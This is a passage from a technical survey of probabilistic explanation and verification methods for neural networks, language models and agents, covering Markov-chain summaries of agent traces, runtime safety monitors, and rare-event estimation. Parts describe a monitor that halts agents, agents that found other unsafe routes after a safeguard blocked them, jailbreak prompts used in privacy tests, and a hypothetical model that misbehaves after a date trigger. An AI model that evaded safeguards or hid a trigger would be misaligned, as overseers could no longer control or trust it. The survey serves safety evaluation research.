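With δ = 0.95, an explanation needs three stations under the uniform distribution and two under the classifier's estimates. Somebody who likes stations 1 and 5 is almost certainly young according to those estimates, and young listeners rarely like all the others. The abductive explanation is the same in both cases because it involves no probabilities, but its third station is there to exclude listeners who are very rare.

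Dependence between features has a similar effect. If x₂ always equalled x₁ in the toy model, holding x₁ at 0.9 would guarantee approval, since x₂ would be 0.9 too. Drawing x₂ independently would still give an approval probability of 0.9.

Scoring a method under a different distribution from the one it sampled can also make a comparison unfair. The companion paper on decision trees tests Anchors, the sampling-based method from the first section, with a precision target of 95%. On the skin-disease dataset, Anchors' rules had 4.8 features and a precision of 33% when it sampled from the training data, and 13.1 features and a precision of 87% when it sampled uniformly. The researchers scored both sets of rules under the uniform distribution, so the 33% doesn't show how the first set performs on realistic patients. Even with uniform samples, Anchors missed its target on six of seven datasets, which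 is better evidence for the researchers' claim that its precision is unreliable.

Another option is to use the rows of a dataset as D. Checking a set S then only requires going through the rows that match x on S, but few rows match once S is large. With 1,000 rows and ten yes/no features held fixed, x may match only itself, which gives an uninformative probability of 1.

### Neural networks

Datasets make counting easy for neural networks too, but Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that searching for an explanation of a single prediction remains NP-hard. They also show that the problem becomes much easier in a global version, which asks for one set of features S that works well on average over all predictions. The global measure is the probability that a randomly drawn input x and another randomly drawn input that agrees with x on S get the same output.

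In the toy model this probability is ½ with nothing held, ⅔ with either feature held and 1 with both. Holding another feature can lower the probability for some inputs, but never the average. Greedy deletion therefore finds a qualifying set with no smaller qualifying subset, and given a fixed dataset it does so in polynomial time for any model. The answer is less specific, though. A lender can use it to see which features settle most decisions, but a particular applicant may be an exception.

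Koriche and colleagues also explain single predictions, but they replace the set of held features with a short linear formula. The formula uses at most k yes/no features, and its value at x must equal the model's output. In their example, a borrower's interest rate of 8% splits into −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. They hold the formula's value fixed, rather than each feature, and measure how much the model's output still varies.

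Minimising that variation exactly is again NP^PP-hard for neural networks, but the variation can be bounded. Among inputs where the formula has the same value as at x, its error equals the gap between the model's output there and at x. The average squared gap is therefore at most the formula's average squared error over all inputs, divided by the share of inputs with that value. If each feature independently keeps its value with probability q, this share is at least qᵏ. With k = 4, the average squared gap is at most 16 times the formula's average squared error under a uniform distribution (q = 0.5), but only about 1.7 times if q is 0.88, so the guarantee is much stronger for inputs close to x. An optimiser can fit the formula to sampled inputs without access to the network's internals. In the experiments, the resulting formulas kept the output more stable than those of LIME, a popular method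 that fits a linear formula around an input.

### Explanations from a reduced network

Most recent work that offers guarantees for neural networks keeps δ = 1 and limits how far the free features can move. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets each free feature range over a fixed interval. *FAME* (2026) and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) cover only inputs within a small distance of x. Their explanations may fail if a free pixel changes by more than that distance.

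Greedy deletion needs one proof per feature, and each proof is slow on a large network. The 2025 method therefore runs the proofs on a smaller network, made by merging neurons that behave alike. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original network's score. If the bottom of the predicted class's range is above the top of every other class's range, the held features are sufficient for the original network too.

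If the ranges overlap, the algorithm looks for a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the counterexample is real, the feature has to stay. Otherwise, the merging was too coarse, so the algorithm splits some neurons and tries again. In a simplified example with three inputs, holding only the third fixed gives ranges of 4–28 and 17–59 when all three hidden neurons are merged. These overlap, so they don't show whether the third input is sufficient. Merging only two neurons gives 8–22 and 37–55, which don't overlap, so the third input is sufficient.

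The same idea could produce probabilities, although Bassan and colleagues don't use it that way. If the range for the class predicted at x lies entirely above the ranges for all other classes on some completion, the original network must predict that class too. The share of such completions is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the original network predicts it.

On images of handwritten digits, the method cut the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds. For traffic signs, the time fell from 6.5 hours to 2.8. The explanations are long. When the researchers stopped the digit runs after 100 seconds, the method's explanations still included 204 of 784 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard approach. Anchors needed less than a second per digit, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient. Many of the others may still be δ-relevant for a δ just below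 1, because Anchors is designed for a high probability and not a guarantee.

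## Markov chains and automata as summaries of sequential behaviour

The descriptions so far relate one input to one output. A chatbot writing a reply or an agent fixing a bug takes many steps, and each step depends on what came before. A summary of such behaviour needs conditions on the history, such as "the last test run failed", which serve as its states. The summary uses logic to assign each history to a state and statistics to give the probability of each next step from that state.

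There are far too many histories to list, so a method has to treat many of them as the same. The methods below differ mainly in how they group histories.

### Automata learned from language models

*Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) studies how to summarise a language model as a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). A PDFA has a finite number of states, each with a probability distribution over the next symbol, including a special symbol that ends the text. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A PDFA expresses statements such as "if the text so far leads to state 3, the next symbol is *a* with probability 0.4".

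The learning algorithm uses two kinds of query. A membership query gives the model a prefix (the beginning of a text) and returns the model's next-symbol distribution. An equivalence query checks whether a finished automaton agrees with the model on every possible text, and returns "yes" or a text on which they disagree.

Two prefixes belong in the same state if the model gives the same next-symbol distribution after both, and still does when any string is added to the end of both. For instance, a model of bracketed text might give the same distribution after "(" and "((", but different distributions after "()" and "(()".

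"Match" is difficult to define because two distributions are rarely identical. One option is to call them similar if no symbol's probability differs by more than a threshold, say 0.15. Then 0.4 is similar to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.6, but 0.4 isn't similar to 0.6. Similarity is therefore not an equivalence relation, and there is more than one way to form groups. In an example with three states that have these probabilities, grouping 0.5 with 0.4 produces an automaton with three states, while grouping 0.5 with 0.6 produces one with two.

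Carrasco and colleagues therefore require an equivalence, under which two distributions that match a third also match each other. One option is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and count two distributions as matching if, for every symbol, both probabilities fall in the same interval. With three intervals, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all match, but with seven, no two of them do. Other options compare only which symbols rank highest, or which have a probability above zero. An equivalence between prefixes is called a congruence if it still holds whenever the same continuation is added to both. It divides all texts into groups in exactly one way, so the algorithm has a definite target.

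The algorithm adapts L*, a 1987 method by Dana Angluin for learning ordinary automata:

1. Keep a table with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns, and fill each cell with a membership query.
2. If adding one symbol to a known state's prefix produces a row that matches no known state, make it a new state.
3. If two matching prefixes stop matching after the same extra symbol, add the continuation that separates them as a new column.
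4. When neither happens, build the automaton and make an equivalence query. If it returns a counterexample, add this text and its prefixes to the table and repeat.

Carrasco and colleagues prove that this process ends with the smallest possible automaton whenever the model has a finite number of groups. Whether that number is finite depends on the equivalence. Take a model with a single letter, which continues with probability 0.4 at positions spaced ever further apart and with probability 0.6 everywhere else. With three intervals, one state is enough. With seven, the model has infinitely many groups and the algorithm never stops. Similarity does worse on this model. An automaton that always continues with probability 0.5 is within 0.15 of the model everywhere, but no method that merges mutually similar prefixes can find it.

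Intervals have a drawback too. With three equal intervals, 0.33 and 0.34 are treated as different, while 0.34 and 0.66 are treated as the same. Small errors also compound over long texts. If the automaton gives 0.5 at every step where the model gives 0.6, its probability for a sequence of 20 such steps is too low by a factor of 38.

The work is purely theoretical and would be hard to apply to a modern language model. Nobody can compare an automaton with a model on every possible text, so a finite search for counterexamples has to replace the equivalence query. Each new state also adds one row to the table for every possible next symbol, or 32,000 rows for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

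Earlier researchers extracted automata from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward as a list of numbers. Some of them studied networks that accept or reject a sequence, where L* applies almost directly because two answers either agree or don't. L* doesn't apply as directly to networks that output probabilities. One earlier algorithm handled these with the similarity approach, clustering prefixes whose distributions stayed within a set distance of each other, so its clusters were partly arbitrary.

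### Fitting a Markov chain to an agent's traces

An agent that edits files or issues refunds is harder to query, because putting it into a chosen history may mean recreating the whole environment. But developers usually have traces, which are logs of what the agent did at each step and how the run ended. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a procedure that turns traces into a Markov chain with two final states, success and failure:

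1. **Featurise.** Convert each step into a list of numbers, using either simple rules (which tool, whether it was a retry, which error code) or a neural network that encodes the agent's written reasoning.
2. **Cluster.** Group similar steps, choosing the number of groups that separates them best. Each group becomes a state, such as "plan" or "retry".
3. **Count.** Estimate each transition probability from how often it occurs in the traces, after adding 1 to every count. With five states and two endings, a transition that never occurred in 20 departures from a state gets a probability of 1/27, or about 0.04.
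4. **Test for memory.** Check whether the next step depends on the previous state as well as the current one.
5. **Test the timing.** Compare how long successful runs take in the traces and in the chain.
6. **Attach intervals.** Compute a 95% interval for each probability, once with a formula based on the counts and once by resampling whole traces.

Step 4 uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances a model's fit to the data against its number of free parameters. A first-order chain predicts the next state from the current state alone, while a second-order chain also uses the state before it. With five states, the first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and the second-order chain has about 150. The second-order chain therefore has the better AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than about 120, the number of extra parameters. If it does, TraceToChain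 rejects the first-order chain.

Step 5 uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Each distribution gives the share of successful runs that finish within one step, two steps and so on. The test covers only successful runs, so a chain with the wrong success rate could still pass.

The intervals in step 6 can be wide. In one example, the estimated probability that a "retry" step leads directly to success is 0.034, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092.

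### Computing the probability of success

Once the chain is fitted, the probability of eventually succeeding has an exact formula:

R = s N r, where N = (I − Q)⁻¹

Q contains the transition probabilities between working states, r lists the probability of succeeding directly from each state, s marks the starting state, and I is the identity matrix. N, the "fundamental matrix", gives the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends. The formula multiplies the expected visits to each state by the chance of success per visit and adds the results.

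Suppose an agent alternates between planning and using tools:

| From | To planning | To tool use | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tool use | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The agent gets from planning to tool use and back with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Starting from planning, it therefore plans 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 times on average and uses tools 0.8 × 1.67 = 1.33 times. The probability of success is 1.67 × 0.1 + 1.33 × 0.4 = 0.70.

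Replacing N with (I − Qᵈ)N gives the probability of success within d steps, which is 0.42 for two steps and 0.59 for four. A developer can also estimate the effect of a change, such as adding a fallback tool that rescues half of the failures after tool use and sends the agent back to planning. The probability of moving from tool use to planning would rise from 0.5 to 0.55, and the success probability would rise to 0.75. This assumes that the agent plans as well after a rescue as it does at other times.

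These extra answers are the reason to fit a chain, because the 0.70 only repeats the raw success rate. If every run starts in the same state and finishes, a chain fitted without smoothing always gives an overall success probability equal to the share of recorded runs that succeeded. This is true however badly the states are chosen, so the match is not evidence that the chain is right. The answers about step budgets and design changes do depend on how the states are chosen.

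### Tests on simulated agents

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests TraceToChain on simulated traces for seven frameworks named after real agent systems. For each framework, a known Markov chain generated 400 traces with some noise in the features. TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of them, and the test compared the fitted chain's predictions with the other half. The predicted probability of success within d steps, for d up to 50, was never off by more than 0.053. With only 200 traces in each half, chance alone could easily produce differences of that size, so the procedure recovered the original chains about as well as could be expected from this much data.

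All seven chains also passed the KS test, but their p-values, all at least 0.776, are suspiciously high. When a chain is correct, its p-value should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so seven values above 0.77 would occur about once in 30,000 attempts. The p-values are probably this high because the test assumes continuous measurements, whereas step counts are whole numbers with many ties. This makes the test too lenient, so passing it is weaker evidence than such high p-values would normally be.

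The bigger limitation is that the traces were generated by Markov chains, so the experiment shows that TraceToChain can find a Markov chain when there is one, but not that agents behave like Markov chains. TraceToChain was not run on raw traces from SWE-bench (software repair) or τ-bench (customer service), because these still lack stable definitions of each step's features. The figures given under framework names shouldn't be taken as results about those frameworks either. For Reflexion, one set of exit probabilities implies that at least 54% of runs succeed, while a ranking elsewhere in the same work gives a success rate of 7%.

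### Warning about danger during a run

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a fitted Markov chain to monitor an agent while it works. Experts choose the predicates, and each combination of true and false values is a state. For a household robot, the predicates might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for more than ten minutes". The unsafe state is the one where the stove is on and the agent has been away too long. At each step, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current state, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

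In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting runs at random would reduce both columns by the same proportion. Halting at a threshold of 0.5 keeps 69% of the completed tasks and 53% of the unsafe runs, so the chain carries some information about which runs are dangerous, but not much. Warnings work much better, but the experiment doesn't include a fixed reminder to be careful, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the chain.

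Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warned of every violation, between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds in advance, with no false alarms in safe drives. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds in advance, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe drive, so those warnings are of little use. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. The probabilities are described as well calibrated, which is hard to reconcile with the false alarms. If the probabilities were well calibrated, fewer than half of the drives that triggered an alarm at 0.5 would end safely, so safe drives with an alarm would make up less than half of all drives. Since three-quarters of safe drives had an alarm, fewer than two-thirds of all drives could then be safe.

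The chains came from only 30 traces per scenario. The researchers calculate that an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would require 185 to 1,016 traces for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks. They treat the states as given, so the calculation doesn't cover errors from badly chosen predicates.

With so little data, smoothing can greatly affect the estimates. Suppose a state has three permitted next states, one of them unsafe, and the agent left it 30 times without reaching the unsafe one. Adding 1 to each count gives the unsafe transition a probability of 1/33, or 3%. If the agent passes through that state 20 times in a run, the predicted chance of an accident is 46%, entirely because of the added counts. Without smoothing, the probability would be zero, which may be just as misleading. ProbGuard limits the problem by adding counts only to transitions that experts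 consider possible. It uses no smoothing for driving, where cars stay in the same state for long periods.

Interventions can also make the chain out of date, because its probabilities describe how the agent behaved without them. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of tool-using agents in which a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without breaking a safety rule, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

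### Learning the states from traces

Choosing predicates by hand takes expertise, and the choice may need revising whenever the agent changes. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns the predicates with a decision tree. The tree is built from questions about the agent's recorded variables, such as "have the tests passed?" or "have there been more than ten iterations?", chosen to best predict which tool the agent will use next. Each leaf becomes a state.

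The result is a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices. It gives the probability of each next state once the agent has picked a tool, but not the probability that the agent picks each tool. A model checker finds the highest or lowest probability of an outcome over all ways of choosing tools. The prototype computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. Both describe the best case, although Koohestani and colleagues call such figures conservative risk indicators. If one tool would lead to success 90% of the time and another 20%, the highest probability of success is 0.9 even if the agent always picks the second tool. A cautious user would want to know the lowest probability of success and the highest probability of failure.

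TriCEGAR is also designed to refine its own states, though the researchers haven't yet implemented this part. Suppose that some traces go from A through M to C, and others from B through M to D. The fitted model then also allows a path from A through M to D, which no trace took. When the model checker reports a violation that depends on such a path, the method should split M into two states. The researchers tested the prototype on 1,000 normal traces of a simulated file-handling agent and 1,000 altered ones. It detected unusual trace lengths and unusual ratios of reading to writing, but the ratio checks raised many false alarms. The researchers suspect that some of the prototype's states are too broad.

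*ATLAS* (2026) instead uses a language model to guide the grouping of an agent's steps, and an automata-learning algorithm then estimates the transitions.

### Checking a tree of possible texts

The simplest way to avoid merging different histories is to make every state a complete text. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, do this for short continuations of a single prompt with their tool, LLMChecker. The number of states can become very large, because with 32,000 tokens to choose from at each step, there are more than 10²² possible continuations of five tokens.

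LLMChecker therefore builds only part of the tree. From each text, it adds the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 80%, or until it reaches a maximum number, such as 15. The remaining probability goes to a single "other" state, where that branch ends. A scoring function then gives each text a number that shows, for example, whether its wording leans male or female. The model checker Storm computes the probability of a property written in PCTL, the temporal logic described earlier, such as "the text leans male at some point within five tokens".

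For the prompt "The player won because", Mistral-7B reached male-leaning text with probability 3.65% and female-leaning text with probability 0.30%. The tree had about 260,000 states and took more than six hours to build, and each property took about seven more hours to check. The probability of male-leaning text was much higher when "player" was replaced with "athlete" or "champ" than with "contestant" or "jock", so a result for one prompt may not hold even for a close paraphrase. In a copyright test that began with the opening words of *Lolita*, the probability of closely matching the original over the next five tokens was 33% for Gemma-7B and 6% for Gemma-2B.

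The results that Gross and colleagues describe as exact are exact only for the part of the tree they built. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or 33%. The true probability of male-leaning text is therefore at least 3.65% but could be far higher, and the missing two-thirds could reverse the comparison with female-leaning text. A check on a shorter tree, of two tokens from Gemma-2B, is more reassuring. Raising the limit from 9 to 32,000 tokens per step increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 but changed the result only from 0.004 to 0.005. A later section covers methods that use the leftover probability to give sound upper and lower bounds.

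### Memory that merged states hide

For longer behaviour, a chain has to merge some histories into the same state, and the main risk is merging histories with different futures. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are impossible. On an easy task, the agent succeeds with probability 0.5 at each step. On an impossible one, it gives up with probability 0.1 at each step. Easy tasks therefore take two steps on average, and impossible ones take ten. If the traces don't show which tasks are easy, the fitted chain may have only one working state, with success and failure each having probability 1/12 at each step.

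| Question | Fitted chain | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of eventual success | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of success within two steps | 15% | 37.5% |
| Probability of success if still running after ten steps | 50% | 0.3% |

A monitor would use the last row, which is badly wrong. An agent still running after ten steps is almost certainly working on an impossible task, but the chain cannot represent this.

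The timing test would detect the problem, because successful runs take two steps on average and the chain predicts six. The AIC would help little, because the previous state is nearly always the same as the current one. In other cases, only the AIC detects a problem. When *Measuring the Unmeasurable* generated 15 sets of traces from chains with a two-step memory, the KS test rejected none of the fitted chains and the AIC rejected all 15. TraceToChain therefore accepts a chain only if it passes both tests.

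Repeated runs provide another check. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, two runs on the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. In the example they both succeed 50% of the time, because the task is equally difficult in both runs. A gap like this is a sign that the runs share something the chain leaves out.

When a chain fails, one can split the traces into more uniform groups, add features or use a model with hidden states. All of these need more data because they add probabilities to estimate. A shortage of data also makes a bad chain harder to detect, since the AIC's penalty for extra parameters is fixed while the evidence for memory grows with each recorded transition. With few traces, a chain will therefore often pass whether or not memory matters.

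Some kinds of memory could escape all of these checks. Suppose an agent sometimes reads a confidential file early in a run and often sends an email near the end. The email is harmful only if the agent has read the file. If many steps separate the two events and the file has no effect on whether or when the task succeeds, neither the AIC nor the timing test is likely to detect the connection, and repeated runs would look independent. TriCEGAR's tree might miss it too, because knowing about the file doesn't help to predict the next tool. Adding the predicate "has read a confidential file" would solve the problem, but somebody would have to think of adding it.

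## Estimating the probabilities by sampling

The simplest way to estimate a rule's precision is to draw inputs that meet its condition, run the model on each one and count how often the rule holds. This needs no access to the model's internals, so it works for a commercial chatbot as well as for a small network. Narrow rules can require many draws, though, if inputs can only be drawn from the whole input distribution D, because every input that doesn't meet the condition has to be thrown away. Getting 100 usable inputs takes about 500 draws for a rule with coverage 0.2, and about 100 million for a rule with coverage one in a million.

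### Intervals and sample sizes

Suppose a rule holds on k of N inputs. If the inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of each possible k depends only on the true precision p. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the values of p that are compatible with the observed k. At 95% confidence, its limits are:

- **Lower:** the p at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%.
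- **Upper:** the p at which k or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%.

For 90 approvals in 100 draws, the limits are 0.824 and 0.951. The toy rule's true precision is 0.9. A test with 100 draws gives an interval that contains 0.9 whenever it has between 84 and 95 approvals, which happens in 95.6% of such tests. This share differs a little for other precisions, but it is never below 95%.

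Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for planning a test, because it gives a sample size in advance:

P( |k/N − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right side equal to δ gives N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). Keeping the error below 0.01 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 18,400 draws, however large the model is, and halving the error takes four times as many. Because the inequality must hold for every possible precision, it gives a larger N than necessary when the precision is near 0 or 1. If the precision is about 0.9, some 3,500 draws usually give the same accuracy. But the inequality also works for averages of scores that can take any value between 0 and 1.

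Tests often find no failures. If N independent draws produce none, the failure rate is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence, because a model that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ᴺ chance of producing no failures in N draws, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. After 1,000 failure-free draws the limit is 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion failure-free draws.

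All three results assume that the rule is fixed before the inputs are drawn. A later section covers rules chosen after looking at the data.

### Certifying language model systems

Lumos, the specification language described earlier, automates this kind of test. Chaudhary and colleagues used it to certify two vision-language models, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, as driving assistants, with yes/no questions about randomly generated road scenes. These are the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, converted into failure rates:

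| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 4–11% | 38–50% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 12–22% | 90–97% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Llava | 70–81% | 29–42% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 39–51% | 10–21% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 27–42% | 37–52% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 12–24% | 9–19% |

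(The stated sample size is 200, but a reported success rate of 83.2% is impossible with 200 draws. It matches 208 successes in 250.)

The 90–97% rate is the right-turn result from the first section, where the correct answer is always "yes". Qwen2-VL fails by refusing to turn when the way is clear, which is too cautious. Llava's failures on stopping seem more dangerous. In one, it replied that the road was clear when a barrier stood in front of the car. When the correct answer to a question never changes, the results also can't show whether a model is perceiving the scene or is just in the habit of saying "no". A model that always said "no" would fail every right-turn test and pass every test about the building.

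Other tests measured leaks of private email addresses. Each of ten specifications consisted of one prompt based on the Enron email archive, preceded by random mixtures of jailbreak instructions. For each of 50 such prompts, BEAVER, the single-prompt tool from the first section, computed limits on the probability that the model would keep the address private. Lumos averaged these limits and added a margin for sampling error. On average over the ten specifications, the probability of a leak was between 24% and 48% for Qwen-3 (4B) and between 10% and 61% for Llama-3.2 (3B). The 95% confidence applies to each specification separately, not to these averages.

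When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one reply per prompt, the interval for the leak rate was only 1–6% for both models. They explain that BEAVER covers every reply a model could generate, while the sampled replies reflect the model's default decoding settings. Someone using those settings would see the lower rate, so a certified probability means little without the decoding settings it applies to.

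### Finding regions where a property nearly always holds

Sampling can also help to find the rules. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, present RF-ProVe, which looks for regions of inputs where a network's output has a chosen property. Each region is a box, meaning a rule with a lower and an upper limit on every input feature. The method works as follows:

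1. Draw 20,000 points uniformly from the input space and record whether the output has the property.
2. Train many shallow decision trees on random subsets of these points. Each leaf of a tree is a box.
3. Keep the leaves in which every training point has the property.
4. Draw n new points in each of these boxes, and discard the box if any point lacks the property.
5. Stop when the remaining boxes contain a target share of all inputs with the property. (This share is the recall, although Marzari and colleagues call it coverage.)

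The zero-failure calculation gives the number of new points as n = ln δ / ln R, where R is the required precision. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, each box needs 1,379 points, and a box with a precision below 99.5% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing.

That limit applies to each box separately. If the trees produced 1,000 boxes that were all just below the required precision, about one would pass. Dividing δ by the number of boxes would give a joint guarantee, and for 1,024 boxes this would only double n, to 2,761. Another gap in the guarantee is that RF-ProVe skips step 4 for any leaf that already contains n training points, even though it kept that leaf because those points had the property.

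On an aerospace control task with a recall target of 90%, the results were:

| Method | Boxes | Recall | Share of exceptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP, which proves every box | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe, an earlier sampling method | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |
| RF-ProVe without step 4 | 308 | 90.3% | 3.4% | 39 s |

Step 4 removed most of the exceptions, so a box that looks perfect on its training points often contains exceptions elsewhere. On an easier aircraft collision task, PREMAP and RF-ProVe both reached 90% with 15 boxes. PREMAP took only 13 seconds, so there is little reason to give up the proof for a network that small.

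The recall figures are estimates from 10,000 samples. Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower limit on recall, but at the tree depth they used, it would require over 1.4 million training points for a network with two inputs. The precision holds for inputs drawn uniformly from the box, so it could be much lower for real inputs.

### Why plain sampling fails for rare outputs

The accuracy of an estimate depends on how many times the event occurs in the sample. Ten failures in 10,000 draws give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the upper limit is nearly four times the lower one. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes about 100 failures, which requires about 100 billion draws if the probability of failure is one in a billion.

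Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating small probabilities with fewer model runs. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, Python code and English words. For each combination, they chose up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities by running the model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion), then allowed each method roughly 2¹⁶ runs (about 65,000). With so few runs, plain sampling usually finds no examples of the token, and the result is then the same whether the true probability is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹.

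Even the reference values are rough for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in the 2³² runs, so the standard error of its estimated probability is 48% of the true value.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, under which the event is common. To correct for the change, each input x that causes the event gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution, and every other input gets a weight of zero. The average of these weights is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability under p.

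In the toy model, the probability that x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.99 is 0.00005, so 10,000 ordinary draws would most likely include no such applicant. Suppose we instead draw both features between 0.99 and 1. Half of these applicants reach 1.99, and each has a weight of 0.0001, because that is the probability of this small square under the original distribution. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005, and 100 draws are enough to get within about 10%. This works because the square contains every applicant who reaches 1.99. If q left out some of them, the estimate would be too low, and we couldn't tell from the sample.

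For language models, the hard part is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton use gradients, which indicate how much each input token raises the target token's score. Their first method, ITGIS, makes helpful tokens more likely at each position but still draws every position independently, so it can miss cases where tokens matter only in combination, such as when the target appears only if the last two input tokens are the same. Their second method, MHIS, takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. It proposes replacement tokens using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm other researchers developed for writing jailbreaks.

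### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling fails if it can't find any input that causes the event. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find one. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a simple distribution to the resulting activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event.

Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each run's activations just before the output into a part along a single important direction and a remainder, chosen so that the two are uncorrelated. It then treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder. In the toy model, this would turn the records of 100 applicants into 10,000 artificial ones by pairing every x₁ with every x₂. With 2¹⁶ runs, QLD gets 2³² combinations, and a sorting step avoids checking each one individually.

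The gain depends on how much each part contributes to the target's score. Detecting an event with probability 10⁻⁸ takes roughly 10,000 runs if both parts contribute equally, but 100 million, as with plain sampling, if only one matters. QLD also assumes that the parts are independent, which being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, it improved for a while but levelled off below the importance sampling methods, which suggests that the independence assumption is the main source of error.

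A simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

### Which methods did best

The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions, where lower is better. The "constant" row is for a method that gives every token the same estimate, and plain sampling can do little better than that here.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
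|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average. MHIS has the clearest lead on the largest model, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. But losses vary widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for one and 2.30 for another.

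Adversarial search is hard to outperform here because researchers have already put a lot of work into it. Any method that finds inputs causing a bad output can be used for importance sampling, as long as one can compute the weights, so advances in jailbreaking can be applied directly. The models are also small enough for gradients to guide the search well.

Search can't work in some cases. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a more worrying case, a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester would have to write documents that convince the model that it is 2032, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies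 in them. Hilton hopes that methods which examine the model's internals could find the trigger without such documents. QLD is far from such a method because it uses only the last layer.

The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returns for the rarest tokens. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu removed the adjustment and used a loss that stays finite at zero. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, one of their own methods did best, tying with QLD on the two-layer model and leading on the other two. This suggests that the adjustment accounted for part of importance sampling's earlier lead.

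GA-AMLS estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones, and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It copies these, changes them at random without letting them drop below the current threshold, and then raises the threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so eight stages that each keep a tenth give 10⁻⁸. QLD did better when underestimates were penalised heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Neither method is precise for a single token, and the spread of their errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten. Some of the artificial activations may also not correspond to any real text.

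### Rare replies to a single prompt

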